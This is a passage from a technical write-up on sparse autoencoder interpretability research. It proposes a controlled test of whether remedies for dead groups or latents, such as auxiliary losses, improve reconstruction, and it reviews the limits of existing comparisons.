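A clean test would train the same group dictionary with and without a remedy, on the same activations in the same order, with equal $G$, $b$, $k$, input normalisation and training length. The choice of data matters because *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* found that death rates differ widely between models. Where few groups die, a remedy can recover little capacity, and the estimated 0.03 points for a 10% loss would be hard to detect. The test should therefore include activations on which a large share of groups die without the remedy.

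Each run should report four things:

- reconstruction error, with its spread over several seeds
- the number of dead groups and the window used to count them
- how evenly the live groups share the active places
- the effective rank of the live groups

The window needs stating because *SynthSAEBench* found that many latents it had counted as dead still fired, but at intervals longer than the window. Usage and effective rank would show whether a remedy had merely replaced dead groups with ones that rarely fire or that use only one dimension.

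Comparing runs with and without the remedy gives only its net effect. Suppose the unexplained variance is 2.0% without the remedy and 1.9% with it. If switching the remedy off for the last part of training lowers the unexplained variance to 1.8% while the same groups stay alive, the recovered capacity reduced it by 0.2 points and the competing gradient increased it by 0.1. The run that keeps the remedy on has to train for just as long, or the extra training could explain the improvement.

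No published study seems to have run this test on group dictionaries. The closest is Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic test, where the singular-value penalty lowered explained variance by about one point. But that penalty controls the groups' dimensions and isn't a remedy for dead groups. Jerpelea and Ananthram removed the auxiliary loss from block dictionaries, but they did so to find out whether it caused splitting.

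Even for ordinary SAEs, the available comparisons mostly show how much a remedy reduces dead latents, but not how it affects reconstruction. Naihin and Stambler found that 61–83% of latents died without an auxiliary loss and almost none died with it, but the runs without it used 50 million tokens and the main runs with it used 500 million, so their errors are not comparable. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which trains SAEs on text embeddings for medical search, kept the size and sparsity fixed. Adding an auxiliary loss cut the number of dead latents, out of 9,216, from 2,713 to 38 with 64 active and from 1,296 to 184 with 128 active. The paper leaves the effect on search quality to future work.
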